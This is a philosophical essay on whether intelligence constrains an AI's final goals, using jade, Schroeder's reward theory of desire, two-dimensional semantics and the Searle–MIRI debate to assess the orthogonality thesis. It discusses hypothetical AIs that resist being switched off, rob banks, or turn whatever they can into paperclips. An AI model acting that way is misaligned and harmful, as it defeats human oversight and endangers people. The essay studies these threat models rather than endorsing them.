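Human brains and artificial networks may also have different natures. The usual example of this possibility is jade. Jewellers use "jade" for both jadeite, a silicate of sodium and aluminium, and nephrite, a silicate of calcium and magnesium. Both are tough, often green and good for carving. Jadeite is denser, so someone who measured the density of jadeite alone and generalised to all jade would be wrong about nephrite.

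Suppose neuroscientists found a mechanism N behind all planning in people and crows, and AI researchers found a quite different mechanism M in artificial networks that plan equally well. We could say that "intelligence" covers both, as "jade" covers two minerals. Or we could insist that only the animals are intelligent, and that the networks merely resemble them, as pyrite resembles gold. We could also look for a more abstract nature that N and M share. Neurons and computer chips are physically very different, but they might process information in the same way.

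*Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) offers some speculative support for the third option. The problems that intelligent systems face may have few workable solutions, so systems with very different materials and histories could converge on similar ones. For example, two systems that learn to see natural scenes have to cope with the same patterns of light and shape. If this is right, intelligence could have the same nature in brains and machines. But the convergence comes partly from the systems' environment, and systems in a very different environment might find another solution.

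Other writers doubt that the samples have enough in common. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI systems to combine superhuman ability in some areas with subhuman ability in others, in patterns unlike those of humans. That would count against a single cluster, since the case for *g* began with the fact that human abilities correlate. Pluralists go further and hold that intelligence belongs to a particular creature with a particular body in a particular environment. On this view, according to *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025), no one can extract "the intelligence algorithm" from an octopus. A serious problem, which the same paper notes, is that if each creature is judged only in its own setting, nearly every species that has survived is intelligent, and the word hardly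 distinguishes anything.

If intelligence is like jade, anyone who proposes a link has to establish it for each mechanism separately. A proof that N brings a concern for survival would apply to people and crows but not to the networks, which are what people who worry about AI want to know about.

### General and instrumental intelligence

Müller and Cannon argue that the case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The premise that superintelligent AI is coming and would escape human control concerns *general* intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The orthogonality thesis concerns *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. Because the two senses differ, the conclusion does not follow, even if each premise is true in its own sense.

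Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with an army. A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out orders. The general has to notice how the situation is changing and decide what the problem now is, and may give up a battle to win the war. Müller and Cannon think an AI could threaten humanity only if it had the general's ability, because a program that can only play chess is harmless however well it plays. But they see no reason why a system that can reconsider its task in this way could not also reconsider its goals.

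Müller and Cannon's main example is an imagined program that wants only to win at Go. Writers on AI risk expect it to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. These writers don't expect it to realise that keeping promises is better than breaking them, or that some things matter more than Go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to expect the first kind of thought but not the second.

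Häggström replies that the Go program could consider all these thoughts, but might rightly reject some of them. Intelligence includes avoiding false beliefs, so a more intelligent agent is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", it is false that keeping a promise is better when everything else is equal. If "better" means something else, the program can agree that keeping promises is better and still not care. Häggström can find no aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal, so he regards all intelligence as instrumental.

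The army example supports Häggström more than Müller and Cannon. The general gives up a battle to help win the war, so the change of plan serves a goal that stays the same. The example shows how an agent can revise its intermediate aims, but not why it would give up its final one.

Häggström admits a weakness in his case. If objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels an agent to act on them, then a superintelligent paperclip maker would give up paperclips. He had argued that an agent that gave up paperclips would never have had them as its final goal. But this argument assumes that an agent can have such a goal and keep it, which is part of what he is trying to prove.

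Both sides treat intelligence as a role. Müller and Cannon want the role to include reflecting on goals, while Häggström thinks a smaller role without it is enough. If good ethical judgement were part of what "intelligence" means, an agent without it would by definition not be intelligent, and we could know this without science. Such an agent could still be dangerous, and Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do great damage.

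### Final goals and the nature of desire

"Final goal" could also be a role term or a kind term. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis usually treat it as a role term. Armstrong adopts the informal rule that an agent has a goal if it brings about similar outcomes from very different starting points. For example, if an agent ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, ice cream is among its goals. For Häggström, an AI's goal is whatever the AI acts to achieve.

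According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely held theory of desire is similar. On this action-based theory, Nora desires tea if she is disposed to get herself some. She may also look forward to it and keep thinking about it, but these are only common effects of her desire.

Warren Quinn gives a well-known objection to the view that a desire is just a disposition to act. He imagines a man who is disposed to switch on any radio he finds turned off, although he doesn't want to hear music or news and sees nothing good in what he does. It seems odd to say that this man *wants* the radios on.

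The philosopher Timothy Schroeder thinks that science can discover the nature of desire. His survey article *Desire* (2006) distinguishes three theories of its essence: that desires lead to action, that they involve pleasure, and that they make us able to learn from rewards. He defends the third in his book *Three Faces of Desire*. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he assumes that everyday words may name natural kinds whose natures we have yet to discover. On his view, we can learn what reward is from the theory of reinforcement learning, which studies how rewards shape behaviour. Since being rewarded means getting something one desires, we should be able to learn what desire is from the same theory.

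Evidence from the brain strengthens the argument. Cells deep in the midbrain send a learning signal in response to reward, and they act on the regions responsible for pleasure and motivation. Schroeder concludes that reward is the common source of pleasure and motivation. On his view, pleasure and action are normal effects of desire, somewhat as wetness is a normal effect of being H2O. To want tea for its own sake is to have a reward system that treats getting tea as a reward. A disposition to turn on radios is not enough for desire, so the theory avoids the problem about Quinn's man.

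The argument depends on combining two senses of "reward": the scientific sense, whatever drives this sort of learning, and the everyday sense, something a person is glad to get. The two go together in people, but if an engineer writes a program that learns from a number called "reward", it isn't obvious that the program wants anything. *What desires are, and are not* (2017) objects to the later version of the theory that Schroeder developed with Nomy Arpaly. It argues that reward-based learning is neither necessary nor sufficient for desire, and that desire is better described by a list of typical features, none of which every desire must have.

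Schroeder's theory also concerns desires, while the orthogonality thesis concerns final goals. If, as Bostrom allows, a system can pursue something for its own sake without desiring it, then some final goals are not desires. Anyone who uses Schroeder's theory to defend a link between intelligence and final goals therefore has to treat final goals as desires.

### A link through reward-based learning

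No one in these debates appears to have proposed the following link, but Schroeder's theory makes it easy to construct. Suppose that scientists discovered two things:

1. Being intelligent consists at least partly in having a working system for learning from rewards.
2. Having a final goal consists in having such a system treat some outcome as a reward.

A working system of this sort must treat something as a reward, or it would have nothing to learn from, so every intelligent system has at least one final goal. If the two claims also state what intelligence and final goals essentially are, this conclusion holds in every possible world. Someone who imagined a brilliant mind that wanted nothing would be imagining something impossible without realising it. Intelligence and goals also need no law of nature to connect them, because the same mechanism is part of intelligence and provides the goals.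 The link therefore avoids the kind of objection that Beebee raised about salt, where a force might fail to act.

There are good reasons to doubt the first claim. Large language models get much of their ability from learning to predict text, before developers train them with rewards. Counting correct predictions as rewards would imply that every program that learned to forecast the weather has accurate forecasts as a final goal. Developers can also stop adjusting a network after training, and it may go on solving problems just as well. Reward-based learning would then have caused the network's ability without being part of what that ability is, whereas Schroeder's theory requires a reward system that still exists.

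But suppose both claims are true. Everything then depends on what the system treats as a reward. In the simplest kind of reward-based learning, a system keeps an estimate $V$ of the reward that an action brings. After each attempt, it compares the estimate with the reward $r$ that it actually got and corrects the estimate by part of the difference:

$$V_{\text{new}} = V_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(r - V_{\text{old}})$$

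The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the correction. If the estimate is 0.2, the reward is 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the new estimate is 0.28. After many such corrections, the system comes to favour actions that bring more reward. The rule uses only the size of the reward, so an engineer could send a reward of 1 whenever a camera detected a new paperclip, or whenever it detected a smile, without changing the rule. Armstrong makes this point about idealised reward maximisers, whose methods work for any reward signal.

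The argument shows that every intelligent system has some final goal, but not that they all share one. In the same way, every child has a mother, though no woman is the mother of every child. This conclusion is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, because a superintelligent paperclip maker does have a final goal.

Reward itself need not be the goal that all these systems share, although Legg and Hutter describe their agents as aiming to maximise it. On Schroeder's theory, a signal in the midbrain is part of what makes it true that someone wants tea for its own sake, but the person wants the tea, not the signal. Some systems might come to want the signal too, but the two claims don't imply that they must.

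Even if a system can learn only from rewards it can detect, this does little to limit its final goals. It might exclude goals whose success would leave no trace the system could ever notice, but it would not exclude making paperclips, which a system can count. On Schroeder's theory, the system need only *represent* the outcome as having happened, even if it is mistaken.

To show that intelligence requires a particular final goal, the argument would need a further discovery about which rewards can produce high ability. Suppose researchers proved that a system could become and remain a good planner only if it was also rewarded for finding out new things. Curiosity would then be a final goal of every good planner, even one that also wanted paperclips, but it might not make such an agent safer.

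## Two-dimensional semantics and the superintelligent paperclip maker

Kripke argued that people who imagine water without H2O have a real possibility in mind but misdescribe it. Two-dimensional semantics, a family of theories of meaning that logicians and philosophers have developed since the 1970s, turns this explanation into a general method. We can use it to ask which real possibility, if any, someone has in mind when imagining a superintelligence that wants only paperclips, and whether that possibility would still be worth worrying about if the person had misdescribed it.

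### Two ways to consider a world

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two-Dimensional Semantics* gives the example "I am a chess player", which either the chess champion Anand or the tennis player Serena Williams might say. If Anand says it, it is true in exactly those possible worlds where Anand plays chess, and if Williams says it, it is true in exactly those where Williams does. Someone who hears the sentence through a wall and doesn't recognise the voice understands it, but doesn't know in which worlds it is true. So the truth of the sentence depends on the world in two ways, because the world settles both who is speaking and whether that person plays chess.

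According to Chalmers and Frank Jackson, what "water" picks out also depends both on which world is our own and on which world we are describing. The word applies to whatever liquid our samples consist of, and that depends on which world is ours. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, whose lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical structure, XYZ. Chalmers's *Two-Dimensional Semantics* shows what "water" picks out in a table, with a row for each world we might suppose is our own and a column for each world we might describe.

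| World supposed to be our own | "Water" in the H2O world | "Water" in the XYZ world |
|---|---|---|
| H2O world | H2O | H2O |
| XYZ world | XYZ | XYZ |

Our lakes contain H2O, so the top row applies to us. In that row, "water" refers to H2O in both columns because it is a rigid designator. If chemists had found XYZ in our lakes, the bottom row would have applied. The diagonal from top left to bottom right shows what "water" refers to in each world if we suppose that world is our own.

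A sentence has a similar table, with "true" or "false" in each cell. Let $T(u, w)$ be the truth value of a sentence at world $w$ on the supposition that world $u$ is our own, and let $@$ be the world we actually live in. The sentence then has two intensions, which are rules that assign a truth value to each world:

$$\text{primary intension: } w \mapsto T(w, w) \qquad\qquad \text{secondary intension: } w \mapsto T(@, w)$$

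The primary intension is the diagonal, and the secondary intension is the row for the actual world. We find the primary intension at $w$ by supposing that our own world has turned out to be like $w$ and asking whether we should then accept the sentence. We find the secondary intension at $w$ by holding fixed what our words refer to in the actual world and asking whether the sentence would have been true if things had been as they are in $w$.

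A sentence's primary intension can be true at every world when its secondary intension is not, and vice versa. "I am here now" is true whenever anyone says it, so every cell on its diagonal is "true". But the speaker could have been at the beach instead, so its secondary intension is false at some worlds. "Water is H2O" is true all along the top row of its table but false in the bottom right-hand cell, because people who found XYZ in their lakes should deny that water is H2O. Chalmers's central claim is that a sentence is a priori if and only if its primary intension is true at every world.

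It doesn't matter how people in $w$ use the word. Ball's *Two-Dimensionalism and the Social Character of Meaning* discusses an objection from Stephen Yablo, who considers a world where "sibling" means "number". Sisters are not numbers, so "sisters are siblings" would seem to be false there, and the same reasoning would show that no sentence is a priori. Chalmers answers that we should keep the word as we understand it now. Given enough information about a world, we can judge what our own word "sibling" would apply to if that world were ours. Similarly, a world where people use "intelligence" to mean height has no bearing on what intelligence could be.

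### From conceiving to possibility

In *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, Chalmers calls a sentence primarily possible if its primary intension is true at some world, and secondarily possible if its secondary intension is. Secondary possibility is ordinary metaphysical possibility. "Water is not H2O" is primarily possible, because of the XYZ world, but not secondarily possible.

This distinction lets Chalmers keep a connection between conceivability and possibility despite Kripke's examples. He holds that whatever is ideally conceivable is primarily possible. This means that if perfect a priori reflection cannot rule a sentence out, some possible world would make the sentence true if that world were our own. Such reflection cannot rule out "water is not H2O", and the XYZ world is the possible world that the principle requires. The same goes for Kripke's other examples. "Hesperus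 is not Phosphorus" would be true if our world were one where different objects appeared in the morning and evening skies, and such a world is possible.

The principle needs the word "ideally" because further reasoning can rule out what seemed open at first, as with the torn restaurant bill. Chalmers also distinguishes failing to rule something out from positively imagining it. To imagine a situation positively and ideally, one must be able to fill in any detail without revealing a contradiction. Bostrom's remark that one can "easily" conceive of a sand-counting AI falls well short of this standard. People who picture such an AI rarely fill in how it learns, what it remembers or how it chooses between plans.

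Chalmers supports the principle mainly by arguing that it has no clear counterexamples. But the framework behind it is controversial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two-Dimensional Semantics* describes its use for words like "I" and "here" as widely accepted, but its extension to words in general as part of much larger disputes. Ball objects to the extended version. He argues that there could be a thinker who would give up any belief given enough evidence, especially if experts told her to. On Chalmers's account, he says, nothing would be a priori for her, so reasoning alone would never rule anything out. The principle would then imply that there is a possible world even for "some sisters are not siblings". Ball concludes that the framework gives little insight into what is possible.

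This is a serious objection to the principle as a general theory. But the case of the paperclip maker needs only one instance of the principle, namely that some possible world fits what people imagine when they imagine a paperclip maker. Ball's thinker gives no special reason to doubt that instance. One could doubt it on other grounds, by holding that perfect reflection would uncover a contradiction in the idea of the paperclip maker, or that there are strong necessities, whose denials are ideally conceivable but true at no possible world. We can suppose for now that neither is the case.

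### The paperclip maker in two worlds

Chalmers uses these tools in an argument about consciousness, not about goals, but we can apply them to the following sentence:

S: Some highly intelligent system has paperclips as its only final goal.

In world 1, every capable planner, animal or machine, runs on a mechanism M. M rules out paperclips as a planner's only final goal, perhaps because it always gives the planner some concern for its own survival. In world 2, the planners run on a different mechanism, M\*, which works with any goal. They predict and plan as well as the planners in world 1, and one of them wants only paperclips.

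Whether S is true depends on how we read "intelligent". On the role reading, anything that predicts and plans well enough is intelligent, while the kind reading also requires a system to share the hidden nature that the samples have in the world we suppose to be our own. The reading of "final goal" matters too, but we can treat it as a role term for now.

| Reading of "intelligent" | World supposed to be our own | S at world 1 | S at world 2 |
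|---|---|---|---|
| Role | World 1 | False | True |
| Role | World 2 | False | True |
| Kind | World 1 | False | False |
| Kind | World 2 | False | True |

The two role rows are the same because a role term applies to whatever plays the role, whichever world is ours. The kind rows differ because what a kind term applies to depends on our samples. If world 1 is ours, our samples have M, so "intelligent" applies only to systems with M. World 2 contains no such systems, so its paperclip maker isn't intelligent and S is false there. If world 2 is ours, "intelligent" applies only to systems with M\*. The paperclip maker has M\*, so S is true at world 2, but S is false at world 1, where nothing has M\*.

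A defender of an a posteriori link has the third row in mind. In that row, S is false at both worlds, but we could find this out only by studying planners and discovering M. To exclude a third world where a system with M wants only paperclips, the defender also needs the earlier premise that the hidden nature excludes the goal in every possible world. Suppose this premise is true.

The two readings give the same values on the diagonals: S is false at world 1 if world 1 is ours, and true at world 2 if world 2 is ours. They differ in only one cell of the table, which concerns what people living in world 1 should say about world 2. Even there, they differ only on whether to call the paperclip maker intelligent, not on how it works, what it plans or how many paperclips it makes.

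### A dilemma for the defender of a link

If S is ideally conceivable, Chalmers's principle implies that some possible world would make S true if it were ours. World 2 is such a world. The defender has two options, and neither rules out the paperclip maker.

Suppose first that "intelligent" and "final goal" are both role terms. The primary and secondary intensions of S are then the same, so S is also true of world 2 in the ordinary sense. A superintelligent paperclip maker is then metaphysically possible, so no necessary link between intelligence and final goals rules it out. Discovering that every planner on Earth runs on M would not change this.

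Suppose instead that "intelligent" is a kind term and that world 1 is ours. S may then be metaphysically impossible, as the defender claims. But world 2 is still possible, and it contains a system that has all the abilities of an intelligent one but lacks the hidden nature that "intelligence" refers to. This look-alike makes excellent plans and uses them to turn whatever it can into paperclips.

The result is the same if "final goal" is the kind term. If final goals are desires and the planners in world 2 lack the reward system that Schroeder's theory requires for desire, then the paperclip maker there has no final goals. It still compares the available plans and carries out the one that leads to the most paperclips.

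We can also avoid the disputed words. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, does this for the argument that machines more intelligent than people would design still more intelligent machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Some critics deny that intelligence is a single property that can be compared across such different systems, so Chalmers restates the argument in terms of specific capacities. Programming ability, for example, might amplify itself if better programmers can create systems that program better still. Other abilities that go along with it, such as some kinds of reasoning, would then grow too.

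S can be restated in the same way:

S′: Some system is better than any human at programming, science and persuasion, and it steers events towards as many paperclips as possible and nothing else.

The phrase "is better at programming" does not seem to name a hidden nature. If a system writes better programs, it is better at programming, whatever it runs on. The two intensions of S′ therefore coincide, or nearly coincide, and if S′ is ideally conceivable it is also metaphysically possible. A defender who insists on the kind reading of S can keep the link only by using a word more narrowly.

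### Mass, schmass and consciousness

Chalmers's argument about consciousness has a gap where the two intensions of a term may differ, and there he accepts that the gap is real. His target is materialism, which implies that the physical facts about our world guarantee all the others, including the facts about who is conscious. He imagines a zombie world, which has the same microphysics as ours but no consciousness. Let P be a complete microphysical description of our world and let Q say that someone is conscious. A simplified version of the argument is:

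1. "P and not Q" is ideally conceivable.
2. If it is ideally conceivable, it is primarily possible.
3. If it is primarily possible, it is secondarily possible.
4. If it is secondarily possible, materialism is false.

The third step is safe if each term in P and Q has the same primary and secondary intension. Chalmers thinks "conscious" meets this condition. Plausibly, anything that feels like consciousness is consciousness, whereas something can look like water without being water.

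"Mass" may not pass this test. Physics describes mass by what it does, such as resisting acceleration and attracting other masses. If "mass" names whatever property does this in our world, a different property, which Chalmers calls "schmass", could play the same role in another world. The zombie world might contain only schmass and other such substitutes. It would then have the same structure as our physics but different intrinsic properties, so we could not use it to learn what real mass necessitates.

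A materialist can therefore grant that the zombie world is possible and still hold that physical properties guarantee consciousness. On this view, the structure that physics describes guarantees consciousness only together with the hidden intrinsic nature of properties such as mass and charge. Chalmers calls this view Russellian monism, after Bertrand Russell. He accepts that his argument can't exclude it, so he concludes only that either materialism is false or Russellian monism is true.

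A defender of the link between intelligence and goals could respond in the same way, with M\* as the counterpart of schmass. On this view, an intelligent system's abilities exclude paperclips as its only goal when combined with the hidden nature of real intelligence, but not by themselves. This position is coherent, and the look-alike doesn't refute it.

Materialism is a claim about what the physical properties of our world necessitate, so a world with other properties in their place is irrelevant to it. The argument about AI risk, however, is about what highly capable systems might do, not about the hidden nature of human intelligence. A system with M\* could be equally capable, just as a falling boulder with schmass instead of mass would still crush a car.

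Chalmers makes a similar point about consciousness. If the primary and secondary intensions of "conscious" differ, which he denies, the physical facts might guarantee consciousness, strictly speaking. He replies that materialism would still be false of the closely associated properties that the word's primary intension picks out. For intelligence, the associated properties are the abilities by which people recognise it. These could still occur with the feared goal, even if intelligence, strictly speaking, could not.

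### Danger without "real" intelligence

A real dispute has taken much this form. In 2014 the philosopher John Searle reviewed Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and dismissed its central worry. He wrote that superintelligent computers would have "literally speaking, no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency", because they would not be conscious. He argued that a malicious superintelligence would be dangerous only if its malice were real, which it could not be without consciousness. Searle treated advanced AI systems as look-alikes of intelligent agents and inferred that people need not fear them, though he was not defending a link between intelligence and particular goals.

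In *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, the computer scientist Hibbard (2014) replied that Searle had it backwards, because the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. Self-driving cars can hurt people whether or not they are conscious, which is why Google put so much work into making its cars safe.

*Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), a reply from the AI safety research institute MIRI, uses one of Searle's own examples. Searle denies that the chess computer Deep Blue literally played chess against Garry Kasparov, since it wasn't conscious of playing. But if you were standing on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue controlled a robotic knight that could crush you, you would want to know which outcomes Deep Blue tends to bring about and how good it is at this, not whether it really plays chess. The reply also mentions the trading firm Knight Capital, which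 lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because of faulty code, though the program had no malice.

Searle concedes much of this. He allows that appropriate behaviour is enough if we want a computer to fly an aeroplane, and finds it easy to imagine a conscious person programming robots to kill every human they see. His argument may show that such robots would not be malicious, but it doesn't show that anyone near them would be safe. (Bostrom's book had already set aside the question of whether a machine could have "true intentionality", meaning thoughts that are really about things, as irrelevant to its concerns.)

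Writers on AI risk can therefore make their argument without the word "intelligence", and in that form it doesn't depend on what a system runs on. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers offers to measure intelligence purely by behaviour. He writes that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world "whether or not these systems are truly conscious or intelligent". *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) explains the orthogonality thesis in terms of a trained system that is very capable and very good at means-ends reasoning. Those abilities don't guarantee that the system will care about human welfare or be averse to power.

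MIRI concedes to Searle that an AI might need something like human consciousness to plan and to model other minds as well as we do, because we don't understand consciousness well enough to rule this out. If an AI did need it, nobody could build an unconscious machine with those abilities. A system's inner nature would then matter a great deal, because it would limit what the system could do.

### Possible, but perhaps not buildable

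A defender of the link can build on that concession by arguing that even if look-alikes exist in some possible worlds, we need not fear them in ours, because nobody could ever make one under our laws of nature.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Twin Earth, for example, can be placed either in a remote part of our own galaxy or in another possible world. If XYZ exists elsewhere in our galaxy, our laws of nature allow it, and a chemist might one day make some. If it exists only in worlds with other laws, we can ignore it for practical purposes. The table for S doesn't specify whether world 2 has our laws. World 2 may have them and differ from world 1 only in its history, in which case an engineer in world 1 could build a planner on M\*. Or M\* may work only under other laws.

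Some look-alikes cannot be built in practice. Block's conversation machine could look up actions instead of replies in its table. For each possible history of observations, the table would list the action that leads to the most paperclips. Changing the entries would make the machine serve any other goal. But if each history were just 100 characters long, drawn from an alphabet of 27, the table would need $27^{100}$ entries, or about $10^{143}$, while the observable universe contains about $10^{80}$ atoms. This paperclip maker therefore seems possible in the widest sense, but nobody will ever build it. A defender of the link could claim that every other design that escapes the link has a similar defect, and that M is the only mechanism efficient enough to work.

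Chalmers takes a milder version of this idea seriously. Much discussion of AI assumes systems designed with goals that are independent of their reasoning. He writes that such designs are "certainly possible (at least in limited systems)", but that it isn't obvious they are an effective route to AI. He also expects the route to affect the goals. An AI made by emulating a human brain would probably share basic human values, while one that evolved by reproducing itself would not be especially likely to defer to other species such as ours. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* dismisses paperclip scenarios as unrealistic, which is also a claim about how intelligence arises in our world, so remote possible worlds have no bearing on it.

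This reply contradicts only some versions of the orthogonality thesis. Arbital distinguishes a weak form, that arbitrarily intelligent agents with any kind of goal can exist, from a strong form, that having a particular goal adds no difficulty beyond working out how to achieve it. If every planner on M\* needed more matter than the universe contains, the strong form would be false, but the weak form could still be true if "can exist" covers worlds with different laws of nature.

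The look-alike argument also doesn't show how likely unfriendly AI is. *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* objects that people who argue for AI risk tend to go from claiming that unfriendly AI is theoretically possible to claiming that there is a substantial chance of it. World 2 supports only the first claim, so the defender is right to ask whether anyone could build a look-alike in our world.

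But once the argument turns to what people can build, the metaphysical necessity of the link no longer does any work. To predict that no AI will ever want only paperclips, the defender can argue as follows:

1. Under our laws of nature, every capable planner runs on M.
2. Under our laws of nature, nothing that runs on M has paperclips as its only final goal.
3. So, under our laws of nature, no capable planner has paperclips as its only final goal.

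Both premises concern natural necessity, and neither depends on what "intelligence" means. Someone who believes in a metaphysically necessary link will want to strengthen the second premise to "in no possible world does anything that runs on M have paperclips as its only final goal". This implies the original premise, but it adds only a claim about worlds with other laws, which is irrelevant to any AI we could build. Without the first premise, even the stronger version doesn't yield the prediction, because it doesn't rule out engineers building a planner on M\*.

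Strengthening the second premise would make it more secure, but not the first. If physicists discovered that they had been wrong about the laws of nature, a link that holds in every possible world would survive, while one that rested on the old laws might not. But the same discovery might show that M\* works here after all, which would refute the first premise, and a necessary truth about M can't prevent that. The first premise is also easier to refute, since a single capable planner that runs on something else would be enough.

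The defender might instead agree with Shoemaker that natural and metaphysical necessity coincide. On that view, our physical properties could not have obeyed other laws, so the two versions of the second premise are either both true or both false. Chalmers mentions a form of this view on which the zombie world is still possible but contains "schmysical" properties in place of physical ones. World 2 would then contain schmysical planners, which no one could build from the materials we have. That would be reassuring only if both premises were true of planners made from physical materials. The view that our laws are necessary leaves open whether those laws restrict capable planners to M and whether M excludes the goal.

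## Stronger necessities and proofs not yet found

The look-alike argument assumes that some possible world fits what people imagine when they imagine a superintelligent paperclip maker. A defender of the link can reply that there is no such world, and therefore no look-alike. The defender could hold that even perfect reasoning could not show this, or that perfect reasoning would show it and the paperclip maker seems conceivable only because nobody has found the contradiction yet.

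### Necessities that leave no look-alike

A link between intelligence and final goals that ruled out even look-alikes, but that perfect reasoning could not reveal, would be a strong necessity, unlike "water is H2O". Chalmers explains the difference using scenarios, which are complete and coherent hypotheses about what our world is like. Someone who wonders whether water might not be H2O is considering a scenario in which the lakes contain XYZ instead, and a possible world matches that scenario. There is also a scenario in which a strong necessity is false, but no possible world matches it.

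Suppose it were a strong necessity that no system both outperforms every human at programming, science and persuasion and steers events towards paperclips alone. World 2, where planners run on M\*, would then be a mere scenario. One could describe every part of every planner there without contradiction, but the world would still be impossible, so choosing different words would not avoid the link.

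Chalmers holds that there are no strong necessities. Most of the dispute has been about possible examples, and one comes from philosophers who think the laws of nature could not have been otherwise. Their view usually allows possible worlds with schmass, something that does what mass does but obeys other laws. To get a strong necessity, they have to exclude those worlds too, so that every possible world has our fundamental properties and our laws. Chalmers sees no good reason to go this far, since the usual arguments for necessary laws concern what counts as mass, not what might exist in its place. He adds that his principle linking conceivability to possibility is a reason to reject the extreme view. This is fair only if the principle has support besides a lack of counterexamples. Otherwise, someone who accepts the extreme view can just as well reject the principle.

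Even the extreme view would leave open whether our laws contain a link between intelligence and goals.

In another example, from theology, some theists hold that an omniscient being exists necessarily, although nobody can establish this by reasoning alone. A godless world would then be conceivable but impossible. Chalmers replies that the arguments for a necessary god all have contentious premises, and that a god whose existence we cannot know a priori exists contingently at best.

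Stephen Yablo made the example harder to dismiss. It seems conceivable that there is a necessary god, and also conceivable that there isn't one. On the standard logic of possibility, whatever is possibly necessary is necessary, so these two claims cannot both be possible, and one of them must be conceivable but impossible. Chalmers answers that a necessary god is not really conceivable. We can easily imagine an omniscient being, but to imagine that it exists *necessarily*, we have to suppose that godless worlds are impossible despite being conceivable. That would make Chalmers's principle false, and he thinks the principle is a priori.

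In *Does Conceivability Entail Metaphysical Possibility?*, Mizrahi and Morrow respond with a deity loosely based on Spinoza's, which has all its attributes necessarily and controls every event. If this deity is possible, everything happens necessarily, so the other worlds we conceive of are impossible. If it is impossible, they argue, some brute metaphysical law must exclude it, because it is logically possible as far as they can tell. But this shows only that the deity is conceivable at first sight. Perfect reflection might show that the idea makes no sense, in which case no brute law would be needed. This answer has a drawback for Chalmers's side, since it implies that able theologians have believed they understood an idea that contains a hidden contradiction. A defender of the link can suggest that people who imagine paperclip makers are making the same mistake.

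Jesper Kallestrup looked for strong necessities in physics. Let D be a quantum-mechanical description of H2O. We learned only through experience that D describes H2O. Polcyn (2020), in *Does the Conceivability of Zombies Entail Their Possibility?*, reports Kallestrup's argument that "D" and "H2O" nevertheless pick out the same thing in every world when we suppose that world to be our own. Chalmers replies that something with the structure D might have quite different chemical properties under other quantum laws. If we lived in a world like that, we should deny that D is H2O. His reply depends on the assumption that the quantum laws could have been different, so it won't persuade anyone who accepts the extreme view of laws.

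### Consciousness and opaque terms

The most important example is materialism about consciousness. Many materialists accept that zombies are conceivable even on perfect reflection but hold that they are impossible. On this view, leaving Russellian monism aside, it is a strong necessity that any world physically identical to ours contains consciousness.

These materialists need to explain why people can't discover the necessity by reasoning alone. Christopher Hill and Brian McLaughlin point out that people think about brains and experiences with independent mental faculties, so they could conceive of one without the other even if the two were the same. Chalmers objects that this explains why people can conceive of zombies but not why zombies can't exist. People also think about colour and shape by different processes, which helps explain why they can conceive of a red square, but nobody infers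 that red squares are impossible.

Polcyn defends the materialists. We use physical concepts to analyse things in theoretical terms, and concepts of experience while having or recalling an experience. Because we use them so differently, the two kinds of concept could refer to the same property without our being able to see this a priori. Polcyn admits that nobody has an uncontroversial example of such a pair, but argues that this doesn't show there can't be one. Polcyn is right, but the argument only keeps the possibility open.

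Proper names might supply examples of strong necessities. Goff and Papineau, in *What's Wrong with Strong Necessities?*, call a term radically opaque if it reveals nothing substantive about what it refers to. If "Cicero" and "Tully" are both radically opaque, then "Cicero is Tully" is a strong necessity, because neither name has enough content to describe a world where the statement would be false. Chalmers replies that "Cicero" at least picks out whoever is at the start of the chain of uses that led to ours, and that in some worlds the chains for the two names lead back to different men. Goff and Papineau regard this exchange as inconclusive, since there is no agreed way to decide how much content a term has.

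They then disagree. Goff still ties possibility to conceivability, holding that a situation is possible if it is conceivable under a *transparent* conception, which means roughly that you know what you are conceiving of. "A million-sided object" is transparent, because anyone who has the concept knows what it is for something to have a million sides, but "David's favourite shape" is not. On Goff's view, strong necessities are therefore due to opaque terms.

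We can apply this test to the paperclip maker. "Is better at programming" and "makes paperclips" both seem transparent, since anyone who understands them knows what a system must do to satisfy them. So if the description of the paperclip maker remains coherent under perfect reflection, Goff's view also implies that the paperclip maker is possible. This kind of strong necessity may help a materialist with "pain", but not a defender of the link between intelligence and final goals.

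Papineau denies that possibility has anything to do with conceivability. He thinks the metaphysical possibilities are the ways history could have gone, causally. Mallozzi (2018), in *Two Notions of Metaphysical Modality*, argues for a similar separation. Philosophers who follow Kripke in basing necessity on the natures of things will reject many of the possibilities that Chalmers derives from conceivability. If Papineau or Mallozzi is right, the fact that we can easily imagine a paperclip maker is very weak evidence that there could be one, though it doesn't follow that there couldn't. On Papineau's view, we would have to ask whether any course of events could lead to a capable planner with this goal, which is close to asking what an engineer could build.

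### Reasons to posit a strong link

Chalmers objects to strong necessities in general because they would be brute, meaning that we would have to accept them without explanation, as we accept the basic laws of physics. He thinks any basic law we learn from experience is a law of nature and therefore contingent.

Suppose he is wrong about this. Materialists have a reason to posit a brute necessity about consciousness, because they believe they have independent evidence that experiences are physical, though Chalmers says their only motive is to save materialism. But nobody appears to have a well-supported theory that requires a brute necessity linking intelligence and goals.

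The lack of a refutation is not a reason to believe in such a link. No one has refuted the claim that every possible superintelligence protects humans, as a matter of brute necessity, or the claim that every possible superintelligence wants to be rid of them. If superintelligence is possible, at least one of these claims is false, yet the lack of a refutation supports both equally.

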